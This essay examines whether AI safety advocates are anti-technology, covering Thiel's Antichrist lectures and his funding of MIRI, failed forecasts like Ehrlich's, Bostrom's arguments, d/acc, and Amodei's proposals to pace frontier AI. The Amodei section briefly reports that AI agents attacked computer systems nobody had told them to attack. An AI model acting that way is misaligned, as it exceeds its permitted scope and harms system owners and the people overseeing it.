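People were calling AI safety advocates Luddites long before e/acc existed. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced that "artificial intelligence alarmists" had won the public vote for its annual Luddite Award. It singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was a Luddite, but thought they had encouraged people who were.

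Musk was an odd winner, since he had helped found OpenAI the month before. But after Atkinson's concession, the charge no longer depends on anyone's motives, which makes it more plausible. Someone who builds AI can still spread fears that others use to block it.

Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that they were protesting against machines that forced them into factories to work for somebody else at falling wages, and that they never opposed technology itself. If he is right, the closest modern equivalent of a Luddite is someone who expects AI to take their job, and the comparison is a rather poor fit for people who fear extinction.

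### Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to appear before the end of the world. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) summarises recordings obtained by the Washington Post. In the first lecture, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer."

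Greta is Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist. Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and whose 2025 book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel added the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second lecture and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the legionnaires as naive people who help to build institutions that a tyrant could later take over.

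Thiel's reasoning doesn't depend on the theology. He set it out a year earlier in the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview recorded in October 2024. He began with two stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Neither writer explains how, beyond having him give hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks the invention of nuclear weapons fills this "plot hole". Since 1945, he argues, people have been able to imagine a war that destroys everything, and people who are frightened enough will give a government powers they would otherwise refuse. So the Antichrist would come to power by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety".

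Thiel then applies this to AI. Like Bayeslord, he is reacting to Bostrom's 2019 paper. He argues that a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone anywhere from programming a dangerous AI. Nobody could move abroad to escape such a government, which he compares to "East Germany with no escape".

Thiel, like Andreessen, thinks that people become nastier in an economy without growth, and he expects their governments to become more autocratic as well. For this reason he calls the limits-to-growth programme "fully Luddite". He also believes that most technologies have stagnated and that without AI "there's just nothing going on", a remark quoted in *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reconstructs his views. He groups Thunberg with Yudkowsky because, in his view, Thunberg would restrict the old sources of growth, Yudkowsky would restrict the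 only new one, and both would need a global authority to do it.

Thiel says that fears of an AI apocalypse deserve to be taken seriously, but that "it's even more dangerous not to do" these technologies. He complains that people worry about nuclear war, pandemics and AI but hardly at all about a permanent world dictatorship, because they see world government as the solution to the other dangers.

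That is a fair complaint about much public discussion, but less so about the people Thiel names. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential risk, since it would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Bostrom co-edited a 2008 book on global catastrophes that includes a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan warns, much as Thiel does, that world government would make totalitarianism more likely.

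Thiel's best evidence comes from existing regulators. He points out that the US drug regulator governs medicines in much of the world because other countries defer to it. Nuclear power is similar, he says, because a company can't design a small reactor and just build it in Argentina when nobody trusts the Argentinian regulator. These examples suggest that one country's caution can hold back a technology almost everywhere without any world government. But they also count against his warning about tyranny, since neither drug nor nuclear regulation has led towards it.

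Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, replies that climate agreements don't work as Thiel suggests. The Paris agreement sets targets, but national parliaments and courts carry them out, and voters can remove the governments responsible. Yudkowsky's proposed international treaty to stop the race for superintelligence would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to check who was using large numbers of advanced chips. Thiel is right that this would need a good deal of global enforcement, but it would leave most of science alone.

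Thiel's view of AI itself also contains a tension. He has compared AI's importance to the internet's in the late 1990s, and isn't sure it will be enough to end the stagnation. Slowing AI down wouldn't reduce growth very much if it is no more important than that, and an AI powerful enough to end the stagnation is also more likely to be powerful enough to do great harm. Thiel could answer that AI is merely the best hope available, and that a society that bans it will also ban the next promising technology.

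Thiel's critics have mostly attacked his motives and his theology. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. Lichtenberg's better objection is that once somebody identifies regulators with the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is any good.

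In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky said that authorities from several Christian denominations considered Thiel's view incompatible with conventional belief. *EA as Antichrist* adds that Christians usually interpret the biblical verse about "peace and safety" as describing people who wrongly think all is well. Read that way, the verse fits people who call AI safe much better than people who warn about it.

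Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and has written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things. At a festival in Aspen on 30 June 2026, he accused Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI, of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter.

### Thiel's money and Yudkowsky's institute

Thiel helped to start Yudkowsky's career. He began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2005, according to a recent book on OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. A year later the two men and the futurist Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became a prominent meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel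 Foundation, more than four times the amount from any other donor in its "past" section.

Thiel explained why he had changed his mind in a talk at the Oxford Union, part of which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Around 2003, Thiel recalled, people at the institute thought that a computer smarter than any human would be dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but they were optimistic and wanted progress to go faster. By 2015, he said, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI. The institute had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp", after the desert festival, and had gone "from transhumanism" (the aim of using technology to overcome human limits) "to Luddite". Thiel saw confirmation in an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky said that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem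 of aligning AI with human interests and should aim to die with dignity.

This history fits poorly with Andreessen's idea of a single campaign. The early circle of the field's first institute included many transhumanists, and its money came partly from an investor who thinks progress is much too slow. If warnings about AI had grown out of the environmental movement, one would expect to find environmentalists among the institute's early staff and donors.

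Thiel makes a different claim, that the institute changed sides. But by his own account, its members already thought AI was dangerous when he liked them, and they later lost confidence that anyone would make it safe in time. An engineer who helps design a reactor, then campaigns against switching it on because she decides the cooling system will fail, hasn't turned against electricity. Whether Yudkowsky is right that AI won't be made safe in time is a technical question, and the institute's mood in 2015 can't settle it.

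### The forecasts that failed

Both men's accusations get much of their persuasiveness from earlier warnings that proved wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Terrible famines did occur, but not on that scale. Plant breeders had developed much more productive wheat and rice, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book came out. Andreessen makes this his first example of a problem that technology solved: "We had a problem of starvation, so we invented the Green Revolution."

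*The Limits to Growth* followed in 1972. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. The team built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years and a sudden decline would probably follow. The argument depends on compound growth. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, so if its use of a mineral grows equally fast, even a very large stock runs out surprisingly soon. Critics replied that the usable stock isn't fixed, because people find new deposits, use less of a mineral or switch to another.

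In 1980 the economist Julian Simon turned this criticism into a bet, inviting Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. All five prices fell in real terms, even though the world's population grew by about 800 million, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, that high prices lead people to look for alternatives, and that a larger population has more people looking. Andreessen lists Simon among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

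The bet is slightly weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Economists who reran it over other ten-year periods of the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time, because metal prices swing so much. *The Limits to Growth* hasn't strictly failed, since its hundred-year forecast, made in 1972, runs until 2072. People often misremember it as predicting that the world would run out of oil or metals by 2000. But Ehrlich's forecast of famine by a specific date was badly wrong.

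Some of these false alarms also did great harm. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials who feared overpopulation sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how a Chinese missile scientist came across European work in the style of *The Limits to Growth*, built his own population models and helped to persuade the government to adopt the one-child policy. These cases support Thiel's fear rather well, because experts used models to predict a catastrophe and governments used the predictions to take control of people's private decisions about having children.

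An essay in Palladium goes back further and looks for a common life cycle in predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. It finds no popular fears of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin saw early balloons, he realised that air power would change war, and hoped it might convince rulers that war was foolish. The first such fear to become popular came straight after the First World War, which had destroyed many people's belief that humanity was progressing beyond war. Writers reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive until they ended civilisation, usually without saying which weapon would do it. Popular movements and statesmen took up the fear, and within a few years of the war governments had created the League of Nations and signed a treaty to limit warships. The fear still appeared in 1932, even in a history of mining.

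Warnings about AI can be fitted to this pattern of a shock, an extrapolation, a fear that spreads into every subject, and treaties to contain the danger. But the example is a strange one for an argument about false alarms, because the war those writers dreaded began in 1939 and killed tens of millions of people. The essay itself says that some of them foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what bombing could achieve. They were wrong that the war would end civilisation, but a government that dismissed them as cranks would have made a worse mistake.

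### Ng on the "anti-AI coalition"

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, criticizes the tactics of AI's opponents rather than their history. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says that an "anti-AI coalition" keeps looking for whatever arguments will slow AI down. He cites a large study in which a British group tested messages designed to raise alarm. He reports that warnings of human extinction largely failed, messages about environmental harm and AI in warfare worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children made people want to act.

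Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to campaigners who use surveys to choose which worries to promote. He also thinks false alarms can do enormous damage. Like the accelerationists, he gives nuclear power as an example. He says that oil companies spent years spreading fear of it and that millions of people died as a result.

If Ng is right, his account partly undermines Andreessen's. Campaigners who began by warning about extinction would now be talking about water and electricity because those topics test well. Market research, rather than a shared hostility to growth, would explain why they sound more and more like environmentalists.

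The evidence of bad faith is thin, however. All kinds of political campaigns test their messages, and a person can sincerely hold five worries and mention the two that voters care about. Selecting messages becomes dishonest when campaigners use a claim they believe is false or greatly exaggerated. Ng's "coalition" is also very broad. It includes lobbyists, politicians, people who want attention, and big AI companies that he says exaggerate the danger to block free competitors. Some of these people want to stop the AI companies and others run them, so it is hard to see what they could be coordinating. Ng's test of whether someone's position stays consistent across audiences is a good one, but it has to be applied to each group separately.

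### How much a record of false alarms proves

A person who has heard many false alarms should trust the next one less. Suppose someone knows nothing about an alarm except that n similar ones were all false. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next is true at:

1 / (n + 2)

After four false alarms, Laplace's rule gives the next alarm about a 17 per cent chance of being true. After 20 the chance is about 5 per cent, and after 100 about 1 per cent. Even a long run of failures therefore leaves a chance large enough to matter if the alarm is about everybody dying. An accuser can fairly object that the rule is far too generous, because it begins by giving every alarm an even chance of being true, and nobody should start that high with predictions of doom.

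The record of past warnings gives only a starting probability, which should change with evidence about the particular danger. If someone starts at 1 per cent and finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, they should move to about 9 per cent. To stay near 1 per cent, they have to argue that the evidence about AI is weak. Many accelerationists argue this, but doing so requires discussing how AI systems work rather than how Ehrlich's forecast turned out.

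The starting number also depends on which alarms count as similar. Warnings about famine and metals concerned shortages, which usually build up slowly and raise prices, giving people time and a reason to respond. An AI that escaped human control might give no such signal. Accusers can reply that AI improves in steps and that engineers will learn from small failures, as they did with aircraft. Simon's bet doesn't settle this disagreement.

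Some of the alarms on the usual list haven't yet proved false. Palladium's list includes nuclear war and global warming. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one, so the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence against a risk that high. The prediction that global warming would make the whole planet too hot for human life came from excitable commentators and was never the mainstream scientific forecast. Counting it as a scientific failure makes the record look worse than it is.

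People prevented other predicted disasters. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists later found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Someone looking only at the outcome might call the warning a false alarm. The ozone treaty is also a counterexample to Thiel, since it restricted a technology worldwide without a world government.

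Critics who call AI warnings anti-growth have good answers to the argument that past warnings helped prevent disasters. Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, so they need to show that it did. Measurements and well-understood chemistry provide that evidence for ozone, but new crops did far more to prevent famine than the population control that Ehrlich wanted. The ozone treaty was also fairly cheap because manufacturers found substitutes for the gases, and there is no obvious substitute for advanced AI. Accelerationists believe that delaying AI would cause deaths, so they would consider a ban on it far more harmful than a ban on one kind of spray can.

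Predictions of human extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. However dangerous the past was, people looking back will always find that every such prediction has failed so far. That record therefore can't show that extinction predictions are usually wrong.

The accusers can reply that this excuses very little. Most of the famous failed predictions were about famine, pollution and scarcity, which survivors could have observed. If a technology often came close to killing everyone, people should also see many near misses and smaller disasters. The same defense applies equally to every prediction of extinction, including the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, so it removes one reason for disbelief without supporting the prediction.

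The accusers can reasonably ask for a forecast that could turn out wrong, as Ehrlich's did. In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before the start of 2030. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after an extinction, Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by then.

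## The reply of AI safety advocates that they favour technology

AI safety advocates often answer the accusation by saying that they favour technology and make an exception for superintelligence. Many want even superintelligence to be built once somebody has worked out how to make it safe. If they are sincere, their aims are very different from those of degrowth. But critics doubt that they are sincere, or that such a large exception can stay an exception.

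### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, announced two new web pages on a mailing list. His announcement, *Sites* (1996), mentions an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The singularity is a supposed moment when minds smarter than humans arrive and the future becomes impossible to predict. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institution to bring it about. Both documents express views that an e/acc follower could hold. In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute.

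Yudkowsky's dislike of environmentalist warnings dated from childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls reading, at nine, a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. He grew up suspecting that anyone who said "technology has risks as well as benefits" wanted either applause or a chance to regulate technology out of existence. He still thinks this suspicion was partly justified, and cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000.

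Yudkowsky's first doubts concerned molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998 he heard other enthusiasts say that people could easily defend themselves against its misuse, for instance behind diamond walls, and he pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. He concluded that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. But he responded by hurrying AI along even more, so that it would arrive first.

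He changed his mind about AI in late 2002, more than two years before Thiel began to fund the institute. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back at his designs from 1997 and realising they would have been deadly if anyone had made them work. He decided to stop until he understood the problem.

Yudkowsky writes that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" at that moment. He describes losing his belief that the long-term future was indestructible and that humanity would reach a wonderful one whatever mistakes he made, though Thiel might read the line as an admission of turning against technology. Yudkowsky wrote these recollections years later and may have made the story neater. The 1996 announcement is better evidence that he favoured technology, since nobody was calling him a Luddite then.

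Other founders of the field had similar backgrounds. In 1998 Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

### Relinquishing technologies or reordering them

One famous early warning, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000, did sound rather like degrowth. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. He called for "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research and even some kinds of knowledge. He also wanted people to find outlets for their creativity beyond a culture of "perpetual economic growth".

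In a 2002 paper on human extinction, Bostrom proposed influencing how fast different technologies develop and which comes first, rather than trying to block them. He called this *differential technological development*. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, and thought that people had more influence over speed and order. For example, vaccines and methods of detecting new diseases should come before the tools for making new pathogens, and defences against nanotechnology should come before nanotechnological weapons.

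Someone who follows Bostrom's principle can want most technologies to develop faster. But they can't tell from the principle which technologies are protective. Yudkowsky was also reasoning about order when he planned to build superintelligence before nanotechnology, with AI as the protection. He later decided that he had put the more dangerous technology first. Accelerationists who expect AI to cure diseases or stop pandemics can likewise say that they are speeding up a protective technology.

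### Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the philosophical case for putting safety before speed, starting from a premise that accelerationists would welcome. A civilisation with very advanced technology could spread to other stars and support an enormous number of happy lives. Bostrom estimated that the galaxies in our region of the universe could hold about 10²³ people at a time, counting only biological humans. On that estimate, every second of delay would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives.

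It seems to follow that people should hurry. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. A ten-year delay removes ten years from a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If every year of that future is equally valuable, a delay is worth accepting when:

Δp × T > d

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of extinction, T is how many years the civilisation would last, and d is the delay in years. If T is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay has to cut the risk by only one part in a billion to be worthwhile. If we count only people alive today and assume that AI would end all deaths, the same delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

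The difference comes almost entirely from counting people who don't yet exist. Bostrom addressed the argument to utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing and usually count future people. He accepted that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since those people might live long enough to benefit.

Another difficulty is that nobody can measure a change in risk of one part in a billion, so an advocate could defend almost any delay by asserting that it helps slightly. An opponent could assert that the delay slightly raises the risk, perhaps by letting a more careless developer get ahead, and Bostrom's formula would then count just as heavily against it. The argument is a reason to value safety much more than speed, but it doesn't establish that going slower is safer.

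Bostrom's argument also doesn't support a permanent ban. If humanity survived but never developed advanced technology, it would lose nearly all of the future he wanted to protect. That future, a civilisation spread across galaxies, is very far from degrowth. It looks more like Verdon's ambition to capture the energy of stars, though Bostrom values the lives rather than the energy.

### Why safety researchers and AI companies share a community

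Later advocates have repeated that they want superintelligence eventually. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a 2022 post called "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". The same year, the blogger Scott Alexander remarked that it was odd for people who worried about AI and people who built it to belong to one community, when environmentalists and oil companies did not.

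AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that both groups of AI researchers think humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI of at least human ability is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give such an AI human values. Oil companies and most environmentalists share no comparable belief.

The AI Impacts post divides environmentalists by their attitude to energy. Degrowth environmentalists reject the goal of abundant energy. Advocates of renewable or nuclear power want abundant energy without fossil fuels, and a smaller group accepts fossil fuels but wants them to pollute less. The post compares AI safety researchers to this last group, which is about as far from degrowth as any of the groups it describes. A commenter complained that the post misrepresents degrowth researchers, who have thought hard about the suffering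 that reduced output might cause. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect where the post places AI safety researchers.

AI Impacts regrets that so few people in AI resemble advocates of alternative energy. Such people would want cures for diseases and settlements in space, but would ask whether it might be better to work on each problem directly than to build a general AI to solve them all. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares moved somewhat towards this position.

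In *Are you anti-technology?*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that they publicly champion nuclear energy and the enhancement of human intelligence. They also support cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). They approve of London's coal-burning during industrialisation because living standards rose so much, even though the smoke gave many people lung disease.

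They argue that superintelligence differs from other technologies in how many people it puts at risk. Inventors may risk their own lives, as may customers who understand the dangers. Coal smoke harmed bystanders, but society survived to benefit from coal and later clean the air, whereas building superintelligence would risk the whole species.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which also accompanies the book, says its authors would think it "a great tragedy" if nobody ever built smarter-than-human minds. They deny that the only options are to build such minds now or never. They answer the objection that people will die because of delay by arguing that a superintelligence that kills everyone would kill the sick as well. They want faster biomedical research, with help from AI systems built for narrow tasks, and they suggest preserving the brains of people who die in the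 meantime.

The reply about the sick is sound if catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but much weaker if the risk is 5 per cent. Brain preservation is little consolation to them, since nobody has revived a preserved person.

Even a hostile critic accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says that they would regard never building it as an existential catastrophe in itself. The essay calls this dangerous, arguing that their utopia would almost certainly bring about our species' extinction too. AI safety advocates therefore face criticism both for opposing technology and for wanting too much of it.

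### d/acc and the progress community

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned Bostrom's principle into a programme. His essay "My techno-optimism" came out in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology is wonderful and that delaying it is very harmful. But he thinks that people should choose which technologies to accelerate, and that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet. He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

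Buterin asks whether a technology makes attack or defence easier. He thinks a world where defence is easier needs less central control, because people can protect themselves without a powerful ruler. Air filters, vaccines and tests for viruses in sewage would make an engineered pandemic less deadly without giving anyone a new weapon. In computing, he favours software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

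These measures would help most against human attackers. It is much less clear how measures such as air filters would help against an AI that outthinks everyone, and Buterin seems to have recognised the problem. In a January 2025 update he proposed legal liability for harm from AI. If that wasn't enough, he proposed as a last resort that governments be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips for industrial-scale computing would need fresh approval from several international bodies every week, and each approval would cover every machine or none, so that no government could exempt itself. Buterin had argued against centralised power throughout, but he still thought such a mechanism might be necessary.

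Some members of the progress community treat safety as a form of progress. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of progress, calls his attitude "solutionism". One of his models is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat because farmers were using up natural fertiliser. The warning was as alarming as Ehrlich's, but Crookes called for an invention rather than a smaller population. He asked chemists to find a way of making fertiliser from the air, and within about fifteen years they had.

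On this view, making aircraft safer improves them. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who calls himself a techno-optimist, criticised Andreessen's manifesto for ignoring the role of regulation in making flying so safe. But solutionism works only if somebody finds a solution in time. The shortage Crookes predicted was decades away, while AI safety advocates mostly ask for a delay because they think they have much less time.

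By 2026 part of the progress community was taking that request seriously. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, argue that the United States should prepare ways to slow automated AI research, though they don't recommend using them yet. They want measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, and they warn that slowing AI could delay new cures.

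They were responding to a letter from employees of the leading AI companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counted 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared. The signatories begin by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down.

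Other advocates want to use those means soon. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The article agrees, and says that existing AI could produce years of growth during the pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) similarly points out that people could keep using today's chatbots if companies stopped building stronger ones.

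### Amodei's attempt to slow down

Dario Amodei's proposals are the most prominent recent test of whether someone can want both AI and a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he is clearly aware that people can die when progress is delayed.

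Two developments had persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argues that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

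Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

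Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

The waiting periods would do more. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are no longer than this because researchers would keep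 using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hopes for a year or two. If the six-week delay gains only two or three days, most of its benefit must come from the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in the meantime. The company has not become slow, either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

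### Do the words cost anything?

Anyone can praise technology before asking for a ban, so a sceptic may give the praise no weight, as Yudkowsky himself used to. Better evidence is what people said before they had a reason to defend themselves, and what they support even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky's early writings are evidence of the first kind. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that many of their readers dislike some of the technologies the two men champion, so listing those technologies isn't an obvious way to win allies. But it is still easy to list opinions, and what AI safety's funders spend on other kinds of progress would be stronger evidence.

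Amodei runs one of the world's most valuable AI companies and plainly wants AI built, so it makes more sense to doubt his caution than his support for the technology. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and can't check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the documents for its stock-market listing, and its latest products came out on schedule. The blogger does believe the company postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

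A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another commenter pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly steps the company was taking. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow.

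Mowshowitz makes a different criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), which is that Amodei says he would stop if he believed nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done or how he would find out he was wrong. This is a serious gap. The criticism also shows that the accusation of being anti-progress fits Amodei poorly, since his critics within AI safety complain that he is racing.

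### Could the exception grow?

People who accept that AI safety advocates are sincere may still fear the consequences of making an exception for AI. The writer Louis Anslow uses the term "safe stasis fallacy" for the assumption that halting technology is safer than accelerating it. Anslow's example is the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more burning of coal. Freezing AI at its present level would similarly leave society with the harms of existing systems, such as disinformation and lost jobs, but without the extra wealth that might help pay for remedies. This is a good reason to compare the dangers of halting and accelerating, but it doesn't show that accelerating is safer.

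Politics could also widen the exception, because a careful argument that one technology is dangerous may reach voters as a general warning against new things. In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point about the pandemic, doubting that governments could send the public anything but very blunt messages. History partly supports this worry. Restrictions on nuclear power and human cloning didn't stop computers or medicines from improving, so caution about one field needn't spread to all the others. Within nuclear energy, however, fear of weapons and accidents made even safe reactors hard to build. By analogy, a ban on superintelligence would put other AI most at risk, including systems for designing drugs.

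The advocates respond by limiting what their proposed rules would cover. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares want narrow medical AI to go faster. But if superintelligence would be as useful as they think, the technology they want to restrict is the most valuable anyone has ever proposed, so it matters a great deal whether the restrictions would end. Amodei's waiting periods end after a fixed time unless a regulator extends them. A ban that lasts until researchers know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe has no end date, and it might never end if they can't agree on what would count as knowing.

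### What a global ban would control

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky once said that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long in a world full of computers. He made an exception for "an utterly unshakeable regime", which is what Thiel and Bayeslord fear.

Yudkowsky and Soares now favour an international treaty. In their book, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states should be willing, as a last resort, to bomb data centres that break the rules. Scientists and businesses use the same chips for work such as weather forecasting and drug discovery, so inspectors would have to look at a lot of computing unrelated to superintelligence.

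The limit would also have to fall as AI methods improved. If better methods halved the number of chips needed each year, a limit of eight chips would have to drop to one after three years to remain equally strict. Yudkowsky and Soares propose outlawing the publication of research into more powerful and efficient AI methods. The limit could then fall more slowly, but the ban would cover ideas as well as machines. Their proposal is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to Bostrom's differential development.

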